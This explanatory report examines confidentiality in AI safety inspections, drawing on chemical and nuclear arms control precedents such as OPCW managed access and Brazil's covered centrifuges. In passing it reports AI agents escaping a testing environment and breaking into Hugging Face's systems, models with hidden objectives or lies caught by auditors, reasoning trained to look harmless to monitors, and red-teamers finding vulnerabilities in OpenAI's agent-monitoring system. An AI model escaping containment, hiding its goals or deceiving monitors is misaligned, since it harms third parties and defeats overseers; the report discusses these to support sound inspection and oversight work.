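# Confidentiality and capability-sensitive information in AI safety inspections

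## What does an AI safety inspection examine, and what can it expose?

In an AI safety inspection, an outsider examines an AI developer, either a company or a state, to check a safety claim or compliance with a safety rule. The inspector might check a claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, or compliance with a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence. This broad definition includes inspections by treaty inspectors, regulators, auditors and evaluators whom a company invites. The company or state they examine is called the inspected party.

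An inspection usually examines a large AI model and what was used to produce it. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the program processes enormous quantities of text and other data, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malicious software.

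The evidence an inspector needs is also useful to a thief, a competitor or a rival state. For example, a precise account of how a safeguard fails lets an inspector judge the risk but also lets an attacker repeat the failure. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing a person with knowledge of past dealings with the large AI companies, that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

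### Who inspects, and what they try to establish

A treaty inspector checks, on behalf of the states that made an agreement, whether any of them is breaking it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed inspections of data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and review documents, training records and possibly code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the inspector must confirm both that the computing a state declares complies with the rules and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. The second task is much harder because the inspector must allow for a government that is determined to hide its activity. Baker and colleagues concede that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have never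 been seriously tested.

Domestic regulators and auditors, working under national law or professional standards, check whether a company is obeying the rules that apply to it and whether its public claims are true. The more certain they want to be, the more access they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks with the model and largely takes the company's word for everything else. The auditor might conclude that there was no sign of the model reliably helping with novel cyberattacks, but could not detect a secret training run. At the highest level, which an agreement between the United States and China might need, the conclusion should hold even if the company uses every opportunity to cheat. This level requires access to training data, weights and physical facilities, and Brundage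 and colleagues judged it infeasible in January 2026.

An invited evaluator has no legal power to compel disclosure and sees only what an agreement allows. It often asks only how dangerous a model is and whether the company's own risk assessment is sound. Government bodies can also be invited evaluators. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators can also examine more than the model. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company provided internal documents, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews (METR, 2025).

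### Four harms

A company or government that says information is too sensitive to show may be worried about any of four harms, each of which needs a different response.

Misuse means using an AI system to attack computers, develop a weapon or do other damage. The victims are members of the public, so an inspector who cares about safety has as much reason as the company to prevent a leak that could enable it.

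Information leaked through an inspection could help a competitor or a rival state build more capable AI sooner. People disagree about how bad this is. A leak to a careless developer could be dangerous, but the spread of a method that makes models cheaper or more reliable could do a lot of good. The harm is clearer in a treaty between rivals, because a state that lost its technical lead through the inspections would regret having signed.

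Commercial loss falls on the company and its shareholders. The loss is real, and firms that expect it will resist inspection, but it weighs less against a public interest in safety than the risk of misuse does. Finally, an inspection can expose military and state secrets, including what a government's systems can do, where they are, and which weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

"Capability-sensitive information" is a narrower term than "confidential information" and covers whatever would help someone build more capable AI, misuse an existing system or defeat its safeguards. A customer's medical question, for example, is confidential but not capability-sensitive, because it wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

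| Information | What an inspector could learn about safety | What a leak could do | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | How the model behaves without safeguards; whether it has a hidden objective | Put the model itself in a thief's hands for good | All four, state secrets chiefly where a government uses the model |
| Architecture and training methods | Whether training encouraged deception or weakened a safeguard | Spare a rival long and costly experiments | Faster progress by others; commercial loss |
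| Training data | Whether dangerous material went in; whether test questions did | Expose personal or licensed material and the choice of sources | Commercial loss; faster progress by others |
| Compute totals, chip counts, cluster layout | Whether a training run crossed a limit; whether any computing is missing from the accounts | Reveal model size, spending and national capacity; help a saboteur | Commercial loss; state secrets; faster progress by others |
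| Scores of unreleased models | Whether the developer is following its own release rules | Tell rivals and investors what is coming | Commercial loss; state secrets for military models |
| Dangerous-capability results and test methods | How much the model helps with weapons or attacks; whether the testers tried hard enough | Pass on the prompts and tools that worked | Misuse; state secrets |
| Safeguard designs and unpatched weaknesses | Whether the protections withstand a determined attacker | Show attackers the way round them | Misuse |
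| Customer data | How people really misuse the system; whether monitoring catches them | Expose private lives and business secrets | Commercial loss; state secrets where a government is the customer |
| Legally privileged material | What managers knew about a risk, and when | Help opponents in court; discourage frank legal advice | Commercial loss |

### The classes of information in turn

A leak of a model's weights is the hardest kind to repair, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, train away its refusals and keep it indefinitely. Access to the weights lets inspectors examine what happens inside the model as well as its outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could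 only send the model questions did not.

Their own experiments gave more mixed results. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. The third task was to spot lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight). The crucial gain in that task came from the first hidden layer the auditor could read, a hidden layer being an intermediate stage of calculation between question and answer. The first two tasks used only small classifiers, so their results may not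 carry over to the largest systems. Still, the experiments suggest that an inspector can sometimes do the job without the full weights.

Even more limited access can expose sensitive information. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders using only an API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model and receive answers, have worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data and trained imitations on the answers. An inspector given generous query limits gains some of the same ability.

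Someone who steals a model's architecture (the arrangement of the network) or training methods can use them to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. Methods can also be easier to take. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a useful training technique may fit into a sentence that an evaluator cannot unlearn. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic kept architecture, customer data and legally privileged information off limits when it gave METR this access in October 2026. The risk of leaking reusable methods may be why it excluded architecture. There is still a strong safety case for inspecting architecture and training methods. Suppose a company monitors its model by reading the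 reasoning the model writes down before it answers. If training rewarded reasoning that merely looked harmless, the monitoring is much less useful, and an inspector would need the training records to find out.

Inspectors can use training data to establish whether a developer excluded certain content, such as detailed material on dangerous pathogens. They can also check whether the data included test questions, in which case a good score may reflect memorisation rather than ability. But the developer does not always own all the data. The questionnaire behind Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists several ways of acquiring data, including crawling the web, licensing material and using data from the company's own products. Licences and privacy law may therefore limit what the company can hand over.

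Inspectors examine compute figures because rules often use compute as a stand-in for capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If a treaty or law sets a limit in FLOP, the inspector needs the total and some confidence that nobody has left out a training run. Brundage and colleagues therefore list allocation logs, training-run records and hardware configurations among the things an auditor may ask for. A rival could learn about the company's budget and engineering from the same records, and a foreign military might study the layout of a data centre.

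An unreleased model's test scores become less sensitive after launch, when anyone can run much the same tests. Before launch, competitors could learn from them what is now possible and roughly when to expect it, and the scores could affect the share price of a company preparing to go public. Inspectors cannot always wait until launch, because developers use new models internally before selling them, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover that internal use.

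In a dangerous-capability test, the method is usually more sensitive than the result. FedScoop reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks in the joint American and British test and 36% of those at apprentice level. A criminal can do very little with those percentages but could do more with the successful prompts and transcripts. Some findings fall in between. The same test found that the model sometimes beat human experts on biological research questions when it had bioinformatics tools, which describes a risk but also hints at a technique. The inspector still needs to examine the method, because a low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the testers made little effort.

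Inspecting safeguards raises the same difficulty more acutely, because an inspector's most valuable finding is a weakness nobody has fixed. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and had discovered new vulnerabilities. Attackers could use a description of such vulnerabilities until the company fixes them. Most of the danger is gone after that, so delaying publication may be better than permanent secrecy. The models used in testing can also be hazardous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside cyber evaluators work with pre-release models that have reduced safeguards. After incidents in such third-party environments, the company asked every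 organisation that does this testing to commit to a set of security practices.

Customer data and privileged material are usually not capability-sensitive, but a company may have the firmest legal grounds for protecting them. Customers' conversations are the best record of how people abuse a system, and they belong largely to people who never agreed to an inspection. Privileged material is mainly confidential communication between a client and a lawyer, which courts generally cannot force either to reveal. It could show that managers had warning of a danger. But in some legal systems, a company that shows such a document to an outsider may lose the protection, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the document.

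### How one figure reveals another

Taking the classes one at a time understates the problem, because some of these quantities determine each other. The clearest case is a rule of thumb for the cost of training:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

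Now suppose that a company keeps the size of its model secret but reports its training compute to a regulator as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and that an engineer has mentioned in a talk that the model saw 15 trillion tokens. Anyone who has both numbers can rearrange the formula:

N = C / 6D = (3.6 × 10^25) / (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^11

The model has about 400 billion parameters. A competitor can use this to estimate what each answer costs to produce, and can see that the company trained on 37.5 tokens per parameter, a ratio that may have taken many expensive experiments to choose.

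The compute figure need not come from the company. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 65 days if the chips achieved 40% of that peak. A chip count and the start and end dates are therefore nearly as informative as the official total. Wasil and colleagues argue that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre would also allow an approximate estimate of its operations, though they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

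The approximation gives the total parameter count only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the formula gives the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The total can be several times larger. The formula also covers only the main training run, so the estimate of N is too high if the reported compute includes failed runs or later stages of training.

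Inspectors can use the same arithmetic. If a developer declares 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but its chips performed 6 × 10^25 operations, it has 2.4 × 10^25 operations left to explain. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as abandoned experiments, or it may come from a second model. The confidentiality of each figure can't be judged in isolation, because publishing any two of the three reveals the third. A coarser disclosure reveals much less. If the company confirms only that it exceeded 10^25 FLOP, someone who knows the token count learns only that the model has more than about 110 billion parameters.

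### Keeping information from the inspector, and from the inspector's readers

A company can withhold information from the inspector, or it can show the inspector everything relevant and then remove passages from the report before others read it. People tend to call both practices confidentiality, but they affect an inspection quite differently.

Withholding and redaction both occurred in a 2026 case in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators could not query the main model involved (withholding) and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report (redaction). METR's review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to a case of redaction alone. The report assesses the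 danger that the model might undermine its developer's work, and METR (2026) received the original text and could judge Anthropic's redactions against it.

When a report is redacted, readers have to trust the inspector. They cannot check the missing passage, but someone outside the company has read it and can tell them whether it would change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues build on this by suggesting that company boards and, in some cases, regulators receive full reports, while everyone else receives summaries or redacted versions. If the company withholds evidence from the inspector, no outsider can vouch for it, and the inspector can do little more than report the gap and claim less.

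On this reasoning, companies should nearly always prefer redaction. The main counterargument is that inspectors leak too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and had probed its public systems in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the thieves used the key for three weeks. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, and the key gave access only to public models, so the episode shows that attackers target evaluators, but not that evaluators lose secrets. In a post on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

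How well such precautions work depends on the type of information. A dangerous-capability score does most of its harm when it circulates widely, so redacting it from the published report removes most of the risk. Redaction doesn't protect a model's weights, because a single stolen copy is enough to cause harm. Training methods fall between the two, because the likely leak is an evaluator who later works for a competitor. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators were discussing measures against this kind of leak, including having company staff observe embedded evaluators (outsiders working inside the company) and a ban on serving at two AI companies at once.

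## How have arms control inspectors worked inside sites that hold secrets?

Arms control inspectors have dealt with the problem of leaks for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, adopted rules in the 1960s that forbade its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learned on the job. The chemical weapons inspectorate adopted a more elaborate system in the 1990s. Site owners and their governments worry that inspections by either body will expose secrets to foreign competitors or spies. Both bodies therefore restrict what inspectors may do with what they see, and let the host hide anything unrelated to the treaty.

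### How the chemical weapons inspectorate keeps secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits ordinary factories as well as military sites, because a plant that makes pesticides may also be able to make ingredients for nerve agents. A factory's recipes and customer lists are valuable to its rivals, so the negotiators added an annex on confidentiality.

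The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may collect. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs for its work (paragraph 1), and inspectors may not record anything unrelated to compliance that they come across by accident (paragraph 8). They must take as little confidential information as possible away from the site (paragraph 2(g)), and photographs and plans needed only for inspecting that site can stay locked up there (paragraph 2(e)).

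Staff may not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after leaving the job (paragraph 7). Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it (paragraph 9). A state must be told at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities on its territory (paragraph 11). An AI evaluator under the same terms would break the secrecy agreement by taking a training method to a new employer.

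The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels, according to the damage unauthorised disclosure could do to the Convention, a state, a company or a person.

| Level | Damage from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to the interests concerned | Routine confidential letters; general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection plans and reports |
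| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious | Samples and their analysis; site plans and photographs; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

The state that supplies information chooses its classification level (Part V, paragraph 5.2). If the state reveals something sensitive during an inspection without choosing a level, inspectors must treat the information as Highly Protected (paragraph 5.5). The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW cannot change it without the state's written consent. A high classification does not stop other member states from receiving the declarations and reports that the Convention entitles them to (paragraph 1.4), and a state may not use a confidentiality claim to conceal a violation (Part III, paragraph 4.4).

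The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, must investigate promptly when there is sufficient sign of a confidentiality breach or when a member state alleges one (paragraph 19 of the Confidentiality Annex). The Director-General disciplines staff who have broken the rules and in serious cases can waive their immunity from the courts (paragraph 20). A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW (paragraph 23). However, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff (paragraph 22), so a company that loses a valuable process cannot claim compensation from it. Because punishing an inspector does not make the information secret again, this lack of compensation is the weakest part of the system for companies.

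### Managed access, step by step

These rules all protect information that an inspector already has, whereas managed access lets the host cover or remove sensitive things before the inspector enters. The Convention's most detailed rules on managed access are in Part X of the Verification Annex, available as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They apply to challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another and the OPCW sends a team to the suspected site at short notice.

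No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the inspection team (paragraph 2). The accusing state may send an observer, who may enter only where the accused state permits (paragraph 55). The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry into the country (paragraph 6). It can then dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, and it has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let the inspectors inside (paragraph 39).

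A guilty host could use those four and a half days to remove evidence, so inspectors watch the exits. They log, photograph and film vehicles leaving the site, and may inspect them subject to managed access (paragraphs 25 to 29). They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip around the boundary (paragraphs 36 and 37). But they may not search people or personal cars on the way out (paragraph 30). People could hardly remove a reactor vessel or a tank of nerve agent this way, but in an AI inspection someone could carry out the 800 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example on a drive in their pocket.

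Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them and may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation (paragraph 33). The two sides then negotiate where the inspectors will go and what they will do there (paragraphs 38 and 47). The host must allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and property rights (paragraph 41). It may also protect national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to hide a violation.

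Paragraph 48 gives seven examples of protective measures. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices (48(a)), cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers (48(b) and (c)), log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data (48(d)). A drug company could therefore let inspectors walk through a control room without seeing the temperatures and pressures on the screens. The inspectors would still see the tanks, pipes and ventilation, which may be enough to judge whether the building could handle nerve agents. These measures suit a ban on physical products much better than they would suit a rule about AI training, because an inspector in a data centre with every machine logged off could count the chips but could not tell what they had been doing.

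The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals in the Convention's three lists, called Schedules, and their breakdown products (48(e)). Otherwise, a laboratory could work out the composition of a commercial product from a few drops. The restricted test gives inspectors only a yes or a no, much like an information barrier on a nuclear warhead. But it misses any chemical the lists omit. Member states agreed to add the Novichok group of nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, more than a year after attackers had used one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

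Under random selective access (48(f)), the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building, and the host opens only those. How well this works depends on how widely the forbidden activity is spread. If k of n rooms contain evidence and the inspectors choose m rooms at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

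Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b rooms from a. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors choose 10. If one room contains evidence, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If four rooms do, the chance rises to about 70%. In both cases the host keeps three quarters of its rooms closed, but a violator who needs only one room can reasonably risk being caught.

Finally, in exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site (48(g)). Fewer people then learn the secret, but nobody else on the team can confirm what the lone inspector saw. The host must give other evidence that anything it has covered is innocent (paragraph 49). The inspection cannot last more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it (paragraph 57).

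The Convention also gives the accused state a say over the report. Under paragraph 61, the state sees a draft within 20 days and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the OPCW's staff. The staff adopt its proposals where possible, but they decide what is redacted. By contrast, OpenAI could itself redact the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face break-in. The inspection team must also assess how much access and cooperation it received, and how far this allowed it to do its job (paragraph 59).

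No challenge inspection appears to have taken place, so nobody knows how well these procedures would work against a determined cheat. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that escorts OPCW inspectors at American industrial sites, reported in an undated guide to the procedure that there had been none anywhere by then. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations. Governments may also avoid making public accusations that they might fail to prove, in which case the threat deters less than the treaty's text suggests.

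### Secrets in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have much more practical experience, because they routinely visit civil plants. Most of the agreements they work under follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conclude agreements based on it.

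Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may pass specific information from inspections only to its Board of Governors, which is made up of selected member states, and to staff who need it for their work. Under paragraph 8, it may require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings on its own premises, provided the drawings remain available for further examination. An AI developer could offer the same arrangement for training records, which would be less convenient for the inspector but have few other drawbacks.

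A state can also object to individual inspectors. Under paragraph 9, it does not have to give a reason, and the IAEA must propose someone else. This lets a state exclude a suspected spy, but also an inspector who is unusually good at finding things. The Board can therefore consider what to do if repeated refusals would impede inspections.

Inspectors can work with limited access because the system relies on accounting. The state records how much nuclear material enters and leaves each area, and inspectors compare the expected amount with what they measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal, since measurements are imperfect and some material sticks inside the equipment. The method cannot find material that never enters the accounts, a weakness that Iraq's secret programme exposed in 1991.

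In 1997, the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places (reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already visiting (Article 4.b). A state has three months to object to an inspector, and its silence counts as consent (Article 11).

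Article 7 entitles a state to managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", meaning knowledge that could help others build nuclear weapons. The inspector and the host both want this last kind of information hidden, as with information that could help people misuse AI. But the arrangements must still allow the IAEA to do what is needed to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This sets a minimum for what inspectors must be able to find out, although a host and the IAEA can easily disagree about what assurance requires.

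By the end of 2025, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, but Brazil had not signed it. When Brazil argued with the IAEA in 2004 about hiding part of a nuclear plant, the two sides therefore had to work out an arrangement under the older rules.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In early 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Brazil used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas at the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes connect the centrifuges in a cascade, and each stage enriches the gas further. Brazil planned to stop at about 3.5% uranium-235, enough for its power reactors, but similar centrifuges can produce the 90% material that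 a bomb typically requires.

Brazil did not want inspectors to see its centrifuges. Squassoni and Fite explain in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a significant commercial advantage. Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours would not be enough to cover the sensitive parts before a visit. It said the technology had taken twenty years of research and cost a billion dollars, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004).

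When inspectors arrived in April, Brazil did not let them see many of the centrifuge components. They could watch uranium arrive and leave but had to stay near the plant, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Brazil's foreign ministry replied that it was offering all the control the IAEA needed. EBC's *Foreign Ministry releases note* (2004) reports the ministry's statement that its proposed procedures would cover all the material the plant produced, including the level of enrichment. The ministry added that ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, had already accepted them.

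The IAEA had to establish that nobody was diverting uranium to weapons, but measurements at the plant's entrance and exit could not fully rule this out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 kg of natural uranium enters the plant, and that 128 kg leaves as reactor fuel containing 3.5% uranium-235 and 872 kg as waste containing 0.3%. The measured amounts entering and leaving match. If a hidden pipe behind the panels brought in another 500 kg, and other hidden pipes carried off what the centrifuges made from it, the measured amounts would still match, because none of the extra uranium would pass a measuring point.

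*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* in October 2004, objected that inspectors would conclude that Brazil's enrichment plant was less efficient than it was, and that nobody would notice because Brazil had no duty to enrich any particular amount. The article estimated that, at its announced capacity, the plant could make enough material for five or six warheads a year if Brazil reconfigured it. Brazil vigorously denied a similar estimate.

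Brazil had a precedent, because the IAEA had for several years allowed the Brazilian navy to shield centrifuges at a pilot plant. The *Science* article argued that the pilot plant was different because it had few centrifuges, so the amount of material unaccounted for was fairly small. In a plant the size of Resende, a discrepancy that looked ordinary could involve a considerable amount of material. The article also warned that Iran could demand the same treatment as Brazil.

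Some critics doubted that Brazil was protecting a trade secret. The article suggested that Brazil was hiding the origin of the design, which might have come from Urenco, a European enrichment company, through former contractors. Squassoni and Fite treat this as a persistent rumour. They found no reason to question Brazil's basic commitment to staying free of nuclear weapons, but they thought its secrecy had undercut the spirit of its promises. It is hard to tell from outside whether a host is covering its equipment for an honest reason, and Brazil had run a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s.

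Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise in stages. On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while panels continued to hide other components. A team returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design, but the IAEA was still assessing the inspection approach, its spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. On 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as confident that the agency could do "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests.

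The terms of Brazil's agreement are known only in outline. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the casings for the later ones. The plan also added seals, cameras or similar measures at the points where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. Brazilian officials had a reason to settle because they treated the agreement as a condition for putting uranium gas into the plant.

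The compromise made technical sense because an inspector looking for a hidden uranium supply needs to follow the pipes and learns little from the shape of a bearing. Outsiders cannot judge whether inspectors saw enough of the pipework to rule out a hidden connection, so they have to rely on the IAEA's confidence that they did. A similar compromise would work in an AI inspection only where inspectors can see the evidence without learning the secret. Records of chips and running times may show whether a training run exceeded a limit without exposing the model's architecture, but they would not show whether the training had rewarded deception.

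### American conditions and the biological weapons protocol

Some governments have decided that managed access does not protect them enough. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but attached conditions to inspections on its own territory. When the Senate approved ratification, it required that no sample collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. A 1998 law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

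The president's power under American law to refuse an inspection goes well beyond managed access. Paragraph 41 of Part X lets a state take measures to protect national security, but paragraph 38 still requires it to provide access within the requested boundary. A president who kept inspectors out of a challenged site would be relying on American law to avoid a treaty obligation, and international law does not accept domestic law as an excuse for doing so.

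The rule on samples is less drastic and better justified. A sample can reveal how a company makes its product, and a laboratory abroad is harder for the company to sue or supervise. But if inspectors suspected an American site, only laboratories in the United States could analyse the evidence, and other governments would have less reason to believe a negative result. Critics also objected that any state with something to hide could copy both conditions.

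The United States went further on biological weapons, rejecting an entire inspection system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but created no inspectorate. Government experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected violations. Its draft article on confidentiality closely followed the rules in the chemical weapons treaty. Inspectors would have had to work in the least intrusive way their task allowed and request only the information they needed.

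On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft. He argued that it would do little to expose cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The commercial worry was more serious than in the chemical industry. A drug company may have spent years developing the microbe that produces its medicine. Anyone who takes a few living cells from the equipment can grow their own supply of the microbe, much as someone who copies a model's weights obtains the model. The security worry concerned biodefence, government research on protecting soldiers and civilians against germ weapons. Declarations and visits could show an enemy which diseases the United States had and had not prepared for.

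The protocol's supporters, including European governments and many arms control specialists, replied that the draft already dealt with these risks. The host would have controlled how much visitors saw on routine visits and could have used managed access during investigations. Drug companies already admitted government inspectors who checked the safety of their products, and American chemical companies were living with OPCW inspections under similar confidentiality rules. The supporters also thought Mahley was judging the protocol by the wrong standard. They expected it to make cheating riskier and give governments a way to pursue their suspicions, which the convention alone did not do, rather than to prove that a state had no weapons.

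Supporters of the draft had the stronger argument on commercial secrets, at least for routine visits, because a company that controls access can keep visitors away from its production strains. Their answer on biodefence was weaker, since merely declaring a secret programme reveals something about it. Yet secrecy also makes it hard for other states to judge a programme's purpose. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs. The government described the work as defensive, but other states had no inspectorate that could check. The United States had not offered amendments to the draft, and the negotiations had collapsed that summer.

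## What must a party show when it withholds something?

A government that stays out of a treaty does not have to admit inspectors, so the United States could reject the draft biological weapons protocol without accounting for its laboratories. A party that has accepted inspection may have a right to withhold something, but the inspectors' question still needs an answer, and the party usually must give them something else in place of what it withheld.

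Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that gives a challenge inspection less than full access to places, activities or information must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of clearing up the concern that led to the inspection (Part X, paragraph 42, in the text published by the OPCW). For example, it might lift part of the cover from a piece of equipment, or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway (paragraph 50). The same duty applies to vehicles that leave the site without a full search (paragraph 29). The general principle, in paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex, is that states may protect their secrets as they think necessary, provided that they still demonstrate compliance.

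Under this rule, a state can make every reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unsure, and Part X does not specify what happens then. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

### Four burdens

The burden of justification is what a party must explain, prove or offer instead when it withholds information. It can include four separate demands, and a rule may impose any of them without the others.

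A party that withholds something may have to give a specific reason. Part X requires only that the host name what it considers sensitive. American courts require more of government agencies. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case about the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that refuses to release documents has usually had to list them and explain which legal exemption covers each part. An AI developer held to this standard would have to say, for instance, that one passage of a test report describes an unpatched way around its filters, rather than call the whole report commercially sensitive. However, giving a reason can reveal part of the secret. American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, because its existence can itself be revealing.

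A party may also have to offer substitute evidence, as paragraph 42 requires. The substitute must address the same question as the withheld material. For example, a developer that withholds transcripts from a test of its model's biological weapons capabilities could let inspectors ask the model their own questions under supervision. This would help show what the model can do, but not whether the developer had described its own test honestly.

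Preserving the withheld material is often the easiest demand to meet, because no outsider has to see it yet. The party keeps it unaltered so that a court or a later inspector can examine it if the dispute continues. With digital files, the party can also give the inspector a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different string. The hash doesn't show that the original file was accurate, and a stored copy of dangerous material also has to be guarded. Still, some AI statutes require developers to keep what they redact, and it is hard to think of a good reason to destroy a disputed record during an inspection.

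Finally, others may treat the party's refusal as evidence against it, which is called an adverse inference. English courts were doing this by 1722, when a chimney sweep's boy sued a goldsmith who had taken the stones from a jewel the boy had found. The goldsmith would not produce the stones, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality. That was fair because showing the stones would have done no harm. American federal courts are now more cautious about lost electronic records. A judge may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

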